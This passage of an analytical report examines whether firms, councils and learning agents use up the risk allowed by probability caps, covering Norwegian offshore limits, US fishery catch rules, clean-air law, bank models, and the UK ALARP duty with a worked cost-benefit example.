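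One Norwegian limit that the companies did not choose does seem to affect decisions. In 1981 the authorities introduced a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 on each of nine types of accident that could disable a platform's main safety functions, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the total. Abrahamsen and colleagues report that the 1 in 10,000 limit still influences the design of new platforms, while the limits on workers' risk have very little effect. Engineers who want a sturdier layout warn their colleagues that a later explosion analysis might otherwise show a risk above the limit. The analysis often arrives after the main decisions, so engineers have a reason to leave a margin. These accounts of how projects run don't show whether the finished designs still cluster just below 1 in 10,000.

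Loose limits may still do harm by directing attention to the wrong task. According to Abrahamsen and colleagues, companies use risk analysis largely to confirm that a platform meets limits it was never likely to exceed, rather than to compare designs and look for improvements. Ersdal, writing from within the regulator, makes the same criticism in *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?* Vinnem describes a "good enough" attitude gradually replacing the legal requirement of continuous improvement.

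Workers' risk fell anyway. Vinnem thinks fixed technical requirements, such as free-fall lifeboats with spare capacity, helped counteract the loose limits. Environmental risk has not clearly fallen, although companies set limits for it in the same way. The limits therefore explain little about either trend.

The specialists also disagree about the remedy. In *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, Aven and Vinnem (2005) proposed a system with no predefined limits, in which companies would judge safety measures by their cost-effectiveness in a broad sense. The chapter *Risk Presentation and Risk Acceptance Criteria* in Vinnem's textbook (2007) still favoured replacing the mechanical use of limits. By 2021 Vinnem advised against abandoning limits, partly because he had doubts about how companies under pressure to cut costs would apply ALARP instead.

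### American fisheries

The Code of Federal Regulations requires annual catch limits in American waters to be set "such that overfishing does not occur". Nobody can count fish exactly, so no catch limit can guarantee this. NOAA's 2009 guidelines, *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Annual Catch Limits; National Standard Guidelines*, therefore require that the chance of overfishing not exceed 50% and recommend that it be lower.

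Regional councils, whose members include people from the fishing industry, decide how much lower. Several of them use a method known as P*, which *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* examines. It works as follows:

1. Scientists estimate the overfishing limit, the largest catch that would not count as overfishing, as a probability distribution.
2. The council chooses P*, the probability of exceeding the true limit that it will accept.
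3. The scientists recommend the catch that has exactly that probability of exceeding it.

The Mid-Atlantic council's scientists fill the permitted risk by formula. The Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) shows that when they have a usable distribution, they apply the permitted probability to it directly. They don't then ask whether a slightly smaller catch would remove a lot of risk.

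The next table shows how the choice of P* affects the catch. The overfishing limit is assumed to follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that allows only positive values. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) measures how uncertain the estimate of that limit is.

| P* | Catch as a share of the median estimate, coefficient of variation 60% | The same, coefficient of variation 100% |
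|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87% | 81% |
| 45% | 93% | 90% |
| 49% | 99% | 98% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council has moved towards the federal maximum. Under its original 2011 policy, it accepted at most a 40% chance of overfishing for a typical stock. Since 2020 it has accepted 45% for a stock at its target size and up to 49% for one at least 1.5 times its target size. For the more uncertain estimate in the table, raising the accepted chance from 40% to 49% increases the recommended catch by about a fifth. The council's *Risk Policy Framework* describes one purpose of the change as allowing more risk and greater economic benefit when stocks are large.

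The change followed a review in which the fisheries scientist John Wiedenmann simulated five possible policies using data for summer flounder, scup and butterfish, according to the *Regional Fishery Management Council Risk Policy Summary Table* (2023). The review concluded that the council could take a little more risk and gain economically. A later round of simulations added an economic model.

This case comes closest to the theory's prediction, because a body that gains from larger catches used most of the risk the federal rule allowed. But the council was also weighing the damage. Overfishing a plentiful stock for a year does less harm than overfishing a depleted one, and the council's permitted probability of overfishing falls as a stock shrinks below its target. A council that only wanted to fill the federal cap would have no reason to set its limits that way. For stocks in a formal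 rebuilding plan, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council risk policy* requires at least a 50% chance of staying within the fishing rate needed for recovery, unless the plan requires a higher one. Where this rule and the council's usual one give different catches, the scientists recommend the lower catch.

Other councils leave more room. The Western Pacific council reduces its catch limits further to allow for social, economic, ecological and management concerns. There and in the North Pacific, scientists may depart from the standard formula only by recommending a smaller catch. In the Bering Sea and around the Aleutian Islands, a separate ceiling of 2 million tonnes on the total groundfish catch can keep some individual catch limits below what the scientists would allow. Boats may also catch less than the limit if prices are low or the fish are hard to find.

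A fixed P* is also a poor guide to how severe the overfishing might be, a weakness it shares with the value-at-risk limits described above. In the table's two examples, a council that accepts a 45% chance of overfishing has an 8% chance of a catch more than double the true limit if the coefficient of variation is 60%, and a 17% chance if the coefficient is 100%.

### Clean air up to the standard

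American clean-air law has a rule that exists because people expected pollution to rise to the legal limit. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to national standards for the concentration of common pollutants in outdoor air. Many rural areas were far cleaner than the standards required. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held that it had no authority to stop states from letting air quality there decline, as long as it still met the standards.

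The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and in 1972 a federal court barred the EPA from approving state plans that would let clean air get significantly worse. An evenly divided Supreme Court left that ruling in place the next year. The EPA issued rules in 1974, and Congress wrote a version of them into the Clean Air Act in 1977 under the name "prevention of significant deterioration".

The 1977 law limits how far pollution may rise above a local baseline. For sulphur dioxide, the annual national standard was then 80 micrograms per cubic metre. Under that standard alone, pollution in a clean area with a baseline of 10 could have risen by 70. The law allowed a rise of 20 in most places and only 2 in large national parks and wilderness areas. Large new plants must also install the best available control technology, which officials choose case by case after considering its cost, even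 if the area has plenty of its allowed increase left.

These rules show that judges and legislators took filling seriously, but they are poor evidence that it would have happened, because the court intervened before the original rules had been in force for long. Lawmakers also had other motives. Pashigian (1985), in *Environmental Regulation: Whose Self-Interests Are Being Protected?*, found in a study of congressional votes that support for the policy came disproportionately from northern cities, which stood to lose factories to cleaner regions.

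Later data do show industry moving towards places with room under a limit. Becker and Henderson (2000), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries*, used records of American plants from 1963 to 1992. When a county failed the national ozone standard, stricter equipment rules applied there, and the expected number of new plants in polluting industries fell by 26% to 45%. Some of this industry moved to counties that met the standard. Such moves would push pollution in those counties towards the limit, though the study doesn't show that they ever reached it.

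### Learning agents under a cost limit

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the constrained version, each unsafe action also adds to a separate cost, and the agent must keep its average cost at or below a limit, d. The limit applies to an average rather than a probability, but the optimisation problem has the same form as one with a probability cap.

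A common training method uses the shadow price from the earlier derivation as a penalty and adjusts it as the agent learns. After each round of training, in which the agent's average cost was C, the program updates the penalty λ:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of each adjustment. If the agent's cost is above the limit, the penalty grows and the agent becomes more careful. If the cost is below the limit, the penalty shrinks and the agent takes more risk. The adjustments stop only when the cost equals the limit or the penalty has fallen to zero. The derivation gave the same two possibilities, so an agent that would exceed the limit without a penalty should settle exactly at the limit.

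Experiments broadly support the idea that machines fill the risk they are allowed. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) trained simulated robots to reach goals and push objects while avoiding hazards. The limit was an average safety cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Agents trained without the limit far exceeded it, so it was binding. Agents trained with an adjustable penalty ended up close to 25. Agents trained with a third method, which is meant to satisfy the limit at every update, tended to finish above it because the method's approximations were too inaccurate.

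As an agent's cost settles at the limit, it can swing above and below it during training, because the penalty changes only after the agent's behaviour has changed. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced these swings by making the penalty depend on how fast the cost was changing as well as on its level. Even when the average cost holds steady at 25, some episodes can cost much more if others cost less.

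These results are clean, but they add less to the case than they seem to, because the agents used their allowance under an update rule that programmers wrote to lower the penalty whenever some of it was unused. The experiments confirm that the mathematics holds when learning is noisy. They don't show how an agent would treat a limit if its training had also rewarded it for staying well below that limit.

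### Banks and factories that stay below

Banks in the late 1990s appear to have stayed below the risk they were allowed. *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002) compared the daily value-at-risk estimates of six large American banks with their trading results between 1998 and 2000. At the 99% level, a bank's loss should exceed an accurate estimate on about one trading day in a hundred. The banks' losses generally exceeded their estimates less often because the estimates were too cautious. The days when losses did exceed the estimates tended to come close together, notably after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998.

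The capital rules of the time gave banks a reason to be cautious. A bank that used its own model had to hold capital equal to at least three times its average estimate, and supervisors could raise that multiple if losses exceeded the estimate on five or more days in a 250-day year. A bank whose estimate was exactly right, and whose daily results were independent, would still have about an 11% chance of five or more such days through bad luck. If it raised its estimate until the true chance of exceeding it was 0.5% a day, that 11% would fall to about 1%. A higher estimate required the bank to hold more capital but made a penalty for bad luck less likely.

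Penalties may be only part of the explanation. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, lists them as a fourth cause, after three that Berkowitz and O'Brien had proposed: the banks' trading results included fee income, which offset some losses; the banks combined different risks as if they were uncorrelated, which overstates the total when some of them offset each other; and large models are difficult to estimate. If these explanations are right, the caution was partly an unintended result of accounting and modelling. The caution was also in the estimates, and a bank with a cautious estimate could still use up whatever trading limit it had set itself.

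Factories provide better evidence of deliberate margins. Many American pulp and paper mills discharge much less water pollution than their permits allow. *Enforcement and Environmental Over-compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) found that when regulators fined one mill, other mills reduced their discharges too, including mills already well within their permits.

A penalty for accidental breaches can make a buffer worthwhile, as in the earlier example of the inspector's imprecise readings. A mill whose discharge can run 30% above its average must keep that average at or below about 77% of the limit to avoid ever exceeding it. Seeing a neighbour fined also makes a breach look more expensive. Treatment equipment comes in large units, so a mill that needs slightly more capacity may have to buy much more than it needs.

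### Drivers and their own limits

Related research studies people who take more risk when something makes them safer. *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Peltzman, 1975) argued that the safety features required in American cars had not reduced road deaths overall, because drivers responded by driving more dangerously, which killed more pedestrians. *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (Wilde, 1982) went further and proposed that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it.

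The weak form of this idea, that people respond to protection by taking some extra risk, follows from ordinary incentives. If a seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver, some drivers will speed up. Evidence has tended not to support the strong form, in which riskier behaviour cancels the whole benefit. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that greater seat-belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, with no significant increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

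Seat belts are an imperfect test of whether people fill the risk they are allowed. No one caps a driver's probability of dying, and drivers bear much of the loss themselves, so the theory of binding caps gives no reason to expect them to return to the old level of risk when they start wearing belts. A company that faces a binding cap and bears little of the loss has a much stronger reason to use the added safety from a new safeguard to increase performance.

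### Which conditions predict filling

Risk-takers are most likely to use up the risk they are allowed when the cap is tighter than they would choose, each small increase in risk still brings a gain, and a margin below the cap has no benefit. The learning agents meet all three conditions, and the Mid-Atlantic council comes close. Both are judged on a calculated risk, so they don't need a margin to stay within the rule. The Norwegian companies didn't meet the first condition because they set their own limits. The mills, and perhaps the banks, didn't meet the third because a margin protected them from accidental breaches, which were visible and expensive.

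That last exception may not extend to catastrophes. If a mill exceeds its permit, an inspector can find the reading, and if a bank underestimates its risk, its losses soon exceed the estimate too often. A company that runs a 2% chance of catastrophe under a 1% cap will usually have no catastrophe to reveal the breach. Uncertainty about the risk leads companies to leave a margin below the cap only if someone is likely to detect a breach and punish it. Otherwise, the uncertainty makes it easier to argue that the risk is within the cap.

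The evidence that people and machines use up the risk they are allowed is narrower than the argument for it. The learning agents and the catch formula use their allowance because people designed them to. The clean-air rule records an expectation, and the case against limits set by industry rests mainly on economic reasoning. The Mid-Atlantic council's move towards 50% is the best example of people choosing to use the risk they were allowed, but the harm was recoverable and the council accepted less risk when stocks were low. No case includes a measurement of the probability of catastrophe before and after a change in the cap.

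## The UK's three regions of risk and the ALARP duty

Britain's duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) has no numerical stopping point. Regulators do use numbers to divide risks into three regions (unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable), which are about forty years newer than the duty. They use these regions mainly to decide how closely to watch a company and how hard to press it.

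### From a coal mine to nuclear power

The usual definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The court held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of British onshore pipeline operators, also quotes a remark from the case that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

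According to Bampton (2025), the owner must make this calculation "at a point of time anterior to the accident". Neither an accident nor twenty years without one therefore proves whether the owner was right to refuse to pay for a precaution.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 gave almost every employer a duty of this kind. Section 2 protects employees, and section 3 protects other people the work may endanger, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant. Both require safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists prefer the term ALARP, and HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats the two terms as interchangeable except in formal legal documents. The principle behind the law, according to the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, is that "those who create risks are responsible for managing them".

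The Act does not define a tolerable level of risk. Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast, and recommended in his 1987 report that HSE publish guidance on how much risk was tolerable. HSE did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. In 2001, *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the scheme to every hazard that HSE regulates.

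### What each region demands

HSE draws the three regions as bands across a triangle, with risk increasing towards the top. A hazard's position depends on both individual risk and societal concerns.

- **Unacceptable.** HSE rules out the activity, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity going.
- **Tolerable.** People put up with the risk for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity. In return, they expect the operator to assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable, and review it as knowledge and technology change.
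- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is insignificant by everyday standards and the operator has it under control. Regulators do not usually ask for more, but the operator must still take any further measure that is reasonably practicable.

"Tolerable" is weaker than "acceptable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a separate nuclear safety regulator since 2014, explains in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that tolerating a risk means keeping it under review and reducing it further when possible, whereas accepting it means taking it as it stands.

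The scheme combines three ways of regulating that HSE found inadequate on their own. The first guarantees everybody a certain level of protection, which in practice means a probability cap. HSE objects that such limits often lead regulators to assume unrealistic worst cases. The second compares the costs and benefits of each safety measure, but this puts no upper bound on risk. The third requires the best available technology everywhere, but then a furniture maker might need the same clean rooms as a medicine factory. In HSE's scheme, the cap dominates at the top of the triangle, the comparison of costs and benefits dominates lower down, and technical standards apply throughout.

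Outright bans are rare. HSE's examples are 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very difficult to contain, and certain lead glazes that once poisoned pottery workers.

### The figures

HSE gives numerical boundaries only for risks of death.

| Boundary | Yearly probability | Whose risk |
|---|---|---|
| Between unacceptable and tolerable | 1 in 1,000 | A worker |
| Between unacceptable and tolerable | 1 in 10,000 | A member of the public on whom others impose the risk |
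| Between unacceptable and tolerable | 1 in 5,000 | Any accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 or more people |
| Between tolerable and broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | A worker or a member of the public |

The workers' limit is high, since a 1 in 1,000 risk every year for forty years adds up to about a 4% chance of death. HSE intended the limit as the most that any substantial group of workers should bear for a large part of their working lives. At the lower end, a risk of one in a million a year is tiny beside the overall risk of death, which HSE puts at about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime.

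HSE based its general figure for accidents with 50 or more deaths on a political judgment about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. HSE had studied the installations, and Parliament discussed the results. After the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warned that the figure might not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

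HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, extended this criterion to accidents of other sizes at sites subject to the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations. It assumed that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, so accidents that kill 1,000 or more people become intolerable above 1 in 100,000 a year.

HSE's policy at the time, set out in the same guidance, was not to enforce reductions where the only problem was societal risk. Instead, it asked operators to adopt cheap measures voluntarily and to look for larger improvements when they replaced old plant. HSE's companion policy for inspectors in its Hazardous Installations Directorate, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* (also since withdrawn), was stricter. It required any measure that was reasonably practicable on the basis of either individual or societal risk. This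 difference is considerable for catastrophes, which may add little to any one person's risk.

HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 390,000 in services. A small group within an industry can face a much higher risk than the average, but these figures are so far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 that it can have had little influence on most firms. The Norwegian oil companies' limits were similarly loose, but British regulators never relied on the limit to produce most of the reduction in risk.

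A low average risk does not rule out enforcement either. Gas incidents in the late 1990s killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, a risk within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants.

HSE is also stricter where safety is cheaper. When a developer wants to build houses near a hazardous plant, HSE generally advises against permission if the risk of death for a typical resident would exceed 10 in a million a year. Existing houses may face a higher risk, because stopping a development costs little compared with altering a plant that already has neighbours.

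### A duty in every region

HSE describes its figures as guidelines to be used with common sense, "not intended to be rigid benchmarks". According to ONR, reasonable practicability is a matter of law, but no general duty requires a risk to be tolerable or broadly acceptable. ONR treats tolerability as a policy that helps regulators decide where to direct their attention.

So a factory could expose its workers to a risk of only one in two million a year and still break the law by refusing a safeguard that costs almost nothing. Conversely, ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, reissued in October 2025, accepts that an operator may do everything reasonably practicable and still be left with an unacceptable risk. The operator has then met its duty, but the regulator may still want the activity to stop. Under HSE's withdrawn guidance for major-hazard sites, by contrast, nobody could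 demonstrate ALARP in the unacceptable region.

The ALARP duty still applies in the broadly acceptable region at the bottom of the triangle, but operators face little outside pressure to fulfil it there. That guidance assumed that an operator who followed good practice in this region needed to do nothing more except consider any obvious and cheap measures. ONR does not usually press for improvements there either.

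### The nuclear regulator's paired numbers

ONR has translated the three regions into nine numerical targets, each with a Basic Safety Level that marks the top of the tolerable region and a Basic Safety Objective that marks the bottom. Three of the targets concern deaths from radiation accidents.

| Risk from accidents at a nuclear site | Basic Safety Level, per year | Basic Safety Objective, per year |
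|---|---|---|
| Death of a person on the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death of a person off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| An accident that kills 100 or more people, at once or eventually | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

ONR's level for large accidents is about ten times stricter than the industrial criterion. If HSE's figure for 50 deaths falls proportionally as the number killed rises, it becomes 1 in 10,000 for accidents that kill 100 or more. ONR's target also includes people who die later.

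The pair resembles the limits and targets of fisheries law, but an operator that reaches either number must still adopt every reasonably practicable improvement. ONR expects a new facility to meet the level at a minimum, and the objective where reasonably practicable. Once the risk is below the objective, ONR generally checks only whether the operator's claims are valid, but it adds that this is "not a green light" for operators to forgo ALARP.

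A few of the levels, such as those for workers' radiation doses, are legal limits, but most are not. If a plant exceeds a level that is not a legal limit, ONR may let it continue only if nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and the operator has a clear plan to reduce the risk. Some old waste stores are in this position. Shutting them down would not remove the waste, and emptying them can temporarily increase the risk, so ONR weighs that increase against the danger of leaving the waste in a decaying building.

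### Good practice comes first

Most decisions about ALARP involve no calculation. An inspector compares the company's precautions with relevant good practice, which means the standards that the regulator recognises as satisfying the law in similar circumstances. ONR ranks the sources of these standards by the weight they would probably carry in court:

1. Approved Codes of Practice
2. Regulators' published guidance
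3. Other written standards, such as those of government departments, standards bodies and trade associations
4. Well-established but unwritten practice in an industry

If a prosecutor proves that a company did not follow a relevant code of practice, the company must show that it complied with the law in some other way. Where good practice is not set out in a code, a company may depart from it if its alternative controls the risk at least as well.

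The method saves effort because the people who agreed a standard should already have weighed its cost against the risk. It also rules out some convenient arguments for leaving out precautions. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, for instance, the guard must be there even if somebody uses the machine for only a few minutes.

Good practice can be less strict than the best practice in an industry. A few companies may adopt much stricter controls than their competitors, but HSE tells its staff not to impose these on everyone else until HSE has evaluated them and recognised them as good practice. Standards can still rise as technology improves. ONR expects the owner of an old plant to compare it with modern standards and close any gap unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate, in which case the owner may still have to make a partial upgrade.

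This approach works less well for a new technology, which may have no established good practice. HSE's answer is to apply whatever existing practice is relevant and then decide from first principles whether to do more. For major-hazard sites, HSE reduced this to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator lists the possible measures and must adopt each one that seems reasonable on engineering grounds, unless it can show that doing so would be grossly disproportionate. ONR wants operators to start with the safest option, so they must justify each move to a less safe one.

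### Gross disproportion

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects a safety measure if its cost, C, exceeds the value of its benefits, B. Under the ALARP test, C must exceed B by a wide margin. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, expresses this with a disproportion factor, F. A company may refuse a measure only if:

C / B > F

With a factor of 3, a measure that would produce £100,000 of safety benefits is compulsory unless it costs more than £300,000. No court has decided what F should be, and HSE has no formula for it. The factor should rise with the initial level of risk, as the remark in *Edwards* about cost implies. Several rules of thumb are in use:

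- At the Sizewell B inquiry, John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for workers. For the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk was low and about 10 where it was high. ONR still cites these figures.
- For major-hazard sites, HSE's withdrawn policy used at least 1, and possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable region, and at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region.
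- UKOPA recommends 10 for pipelines, unless a company has already established its own value.

A high factor also gives some protection against underestimating benefits. If an analyst underestimates them threefold, a company using a factor of 3 will still adopt every measure whose true benefits exceed its cost. HSE warned that estimates of an accident's frequency could be wrong tenfold or more, so even a factor of 10 may not be enough for rare accidents.

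Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, an accused employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Inspectors place the same burden on employers before any prosecution. An employer that cannot demonstrate gross disproportion must adopt the measure.

HSE will not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a company's sole argument, and expects the company to test how far its conclusion depends on uncertain assumptions. Under HSE's withdrawn policy, a company could not use the analysis to reject a measure at all if serious harm was plausible but the science was very uncertain.

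The words "gross disproportion" do not appear in the Act's general duties, and the test's legal authority is less secure than regulators' guidance suggests. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) cites a 2011 Supreme Court case, *Baker v Quantum*, in which the test was described as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". Regulators still apply the test, and the government plans to define it in legislation for the nuclear industry.

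### What counts as a cost

The sacrifice includes the cost of buying, installing and maintaining a safeguard, and of training people to use it. HSE also counts productivity losses that result directly from the safeguard, and ONR counts the profit a power station loses while it is shut for the work. Only the extra loss counts. If engineers can fit the safeguard by extending a planned shutdown by two days, the operator may include only those two days.

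This rule matters for any safeguard that restricts a profitable activity. A pressure limit that cuts a plant's output by a tenth is a larger sacrifice when the product sells for more, so high profits can strengthen the case against the limit.

A company must subtract some of its own gains from the cost of a safeguard, such as the money it saves on repairs and lost production if the safeguard makes breakdowns less likely. HSE does not require it to subtract the value of a better reputation or the profits it might make by selling extra output. The company may not inflate the cost by pricing a luxury version of a safeguard when a standard one would work equally well.

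Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant, because otherwise a struggling firm could lawfully expose its workers to more danger than a rich competitor. ONR accepts that doing too many improvements at once may be unsafe, so an operator can sometimes justify doing the work in stages.

The comparison also leaves out effects beyond the company's control. A railway raising its fares does not have to consider whether some passengers will switch to cars, which are more dangerous. HSE regards that as a question for government.

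### One measure, worked through

To compare costs with risks, an analyst needs a value of preventing a fatality. If each of 100,000 people would pay £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. That £1 million isn't the price of a particular person's life. HSE used this value in 2001, taking it from the government's appraisals of road schemes, and doubled it for deaths from cancer. HSE later gave a 2008 figure of £1.65 million. The example below uses £2.5 million, an industry estimate that UKOPA obtained by adjusting HSE's 2001 figure for inflation to 2025. It isn't an official value, and UKOPA treats it as a minimum.

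Suppose a fuel depot has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill all 20 people in a nearby row of houses. Each resident's risk is at the top of the tolerable region for the public. An automatic shut-off valve that lasts 25 years would reduce the probability to 1 in 50,000. It would cost £400,000 to install and £8,000 a year to maintain. An explosion would also destroy £50 million of the operator's property. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the value of preventing a fatality.

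| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in yearly probability | 1/10,000 − 1/50,000 | 0.00008 |
| Expected deaths prevented over 25 years | 0.00008 × 20 × 25 | 0.04 |
| Value of the safety benefit | 0.04 × £2.5 million | £100,000 |
| Cost of the valve over 25 years | £400,000 + 25 × £8,000 | £600,000 |
| Expected saving in property damage | 0.00008 × £50 million × 25 | £100,000 |
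| Net cost | £600,000 − £100,000 | £500,000 |
| Cost divided by benefit | £500,000 / £100,000 | 5 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the valve because it costs five times what it is worth. Under the ALARP test, a factor of 10 is appropriate for such a high risk to the public, so the operator must fit the valve, and would have to even at twice the net cost.

If the same expected deaths were spread across 2,000 people, each with a yearly risk of one in a million from unconnected accidents, the ratio would be the same. But a factor of about 2 would apply, and the operator could refuse. The test therefore gives extra weight to people who already face a high risk, even when the expected deaths are the same.

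A fuller calculation would discount future costs and benefits. HSE recommends a rate of 3.5% a year for costs and an effective rate of 1.5% for health and safety benefits, because it assumes that people value safety more as they become richer. HSE's *Cost-benefits detailed analysis*, an appraisal of changes to accident-reporting rules, uses the same rates. Discounting raises the ratio for the valve from 5 to about 5.6, or to about 8.5 with HSE's older value of £1.65 million as well, but the verdict stays the same in both cases.

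The probability of the explosion matters far more. If it were 1 in 100,000, and the valve still cut it by four-fifths, the ratio would be 59 and the operator could refuse. An operator that wants to avoid the expense therefore has a reason to look for a lower estimate, as it would under a cap. The burden of proof helps only if the regulator can challenge the estimate. If the valve is already good practice at similar depots, the operator can't use the calculation to avoid installing it.

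In a simpler example, HSE says that spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is "obviously proportionate". That depends on how likely the explosion is, which HSE does not state. If the explosion had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, preventing it for 25 years would be worth only about £9,400 at UKOPA's value. The cost would be more than a hundred times the benefit, far beyond any of the usual factors. For very rare catastrophes, the weighting towards safety can be much too small to make an expensive measure compulsory.

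### Why the test can't justify removing a safeguard

A company might argue that the same test should let it remove any safeguard whose cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose the depot's operator wants to take out the valve after ten years. It can no longer recover the £400,000 installation cost, so removal would save only the £8,000 a year for maintenance. The expected damage to its own property would rise by £4,000 a year, leaving a net saving of £4,000. The lost safety benefit is also worth £4,000 a year, so the ratio of the net cost of keeping the valve to its safety benefit is 1, which is far from gross disproportion.

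The argument would fail even for a safeguard with high running costs. In *Edwards*, the sacrifice is what a company gives up to avert a risk, but a company that removes a safeguard is increasing a risk to save money. HSE also normally starts from the company's present situation, including its existing safeguards, when judging what more the company should do. Its principles for cost-benefit analysis forbid companies from using it to undermine existing standards.

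The general rule has exceptions. HSE's withdrawn policy for major hazards allowed a company to relax its controls if, for example, new evidence showed that a substance was far less toxic than previously thought, or if far fewer people were at risk. The policy did not allow a less protective option merely because it was much cheaper. HSE also lets a company that has voluntarily gone beyond good practice return to the ordinary standard, provided that standard is ALARP. This exception weakens the general rule, but without it companies might hesitate to try an extra safeguard for fear of having to keep it forever.

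### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission took the UK to court over the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". A 1989 European directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work. It lets governments limit employers' responsibility only for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control, or for exceptional events whose consequences they could not have avoided with all due care. The Commission argued that employers must therefore answer for all other harm, and that British law had added an excuse based on cost.

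The European Court of Justice dismissed the case (C-127/05) in June 2007. It held that the directive did not require liability without fault and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording failed to ensure workers' safety. The UK could therefore keep its law, but the court did not endorse gross disproportion as the right way to balance cost against safety.

### The present state of the guidance

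The duty rests on the 1974 Act and case law, but much of the advice on applying it is old and under revision. By June 2025, HSE had moved *Reducing risks, protecting people* and its 2001 guidelines for inspectors to the National Archives' website. It was reviewing the guidelines and preparing to republish the three-region scheme as web pages without changing its principles. By the end of January 2026, HSE had also marked its two ALARP documents for major-hazard sites as withdrawn. These documents contained its most detailed advice on how the factor should rise with risk. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis still list the Sizewell B figures.

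ONR's guidance is still in force and still uses the 2001 scheme. A new edition of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), which contains its paired levels and objectives, has gone out for consultation. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, the UK government also promised an expert panel to define "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable" more clearly for the nuclear industry, but left the scheme unchanged.

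## What the duty changes in the optimizer's choice

In the earlier worked example, a developer gained 1,000√p from accepting a probability p of a catastrophe that would do 10,000 of harm to society. Under a 1% cap, it chose exactly 1%. Under ALARP, the same developer must keep reducing risk until the benefit it would give up for the next reduction is grossly larger than the expected harm that reduction would prevent.

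### The duty as a price on risk

Let L be society's loss from a catastrophe and g the disproportion factor. A small reduction in risk, Δp, lowers society's expected loss by LΔp and costs the developer B′(p)Δp in benefit. The developer may refuse only if the cost is more than g times the reduction in expected loss, so risk must fall until:

B′(p) = gL

On this benefit curve B′(p) is 500/√p, which gives p = (500/gL)². With L = 10,000, the results are:

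| Rule | Risk chosen | Benefit | Society's expected loss | Society's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% cap alone | 1% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Duty, g = 1 | 0.25% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Duty, g = 2 | 0.0625% | 25 | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| Duty, g = 3 | 0.028% | 16.7 | 2.8 | 13.9 |
| Duty, g = 10 | 0.0025% | 5 | 0.25 | 4.75 |

The developer would still prefer more risk, so it takes as much as the duty allows and in that sense still fills a limit. But the limit now depends on what the next safeguard would cost and how much harm it would prevent, so a cheap new safeguard lowers it. The developer chooses as if it were maximising B(p) − gLp, in which every unit of risk carries a penalty of gL. The duty fixes this penalty and lets the risk vary, while a cap does the reverse. Under the 1% cap, the penalty came to 5,000, made up of the developer's own loss of 2,000 and a shadow price of 3,000.

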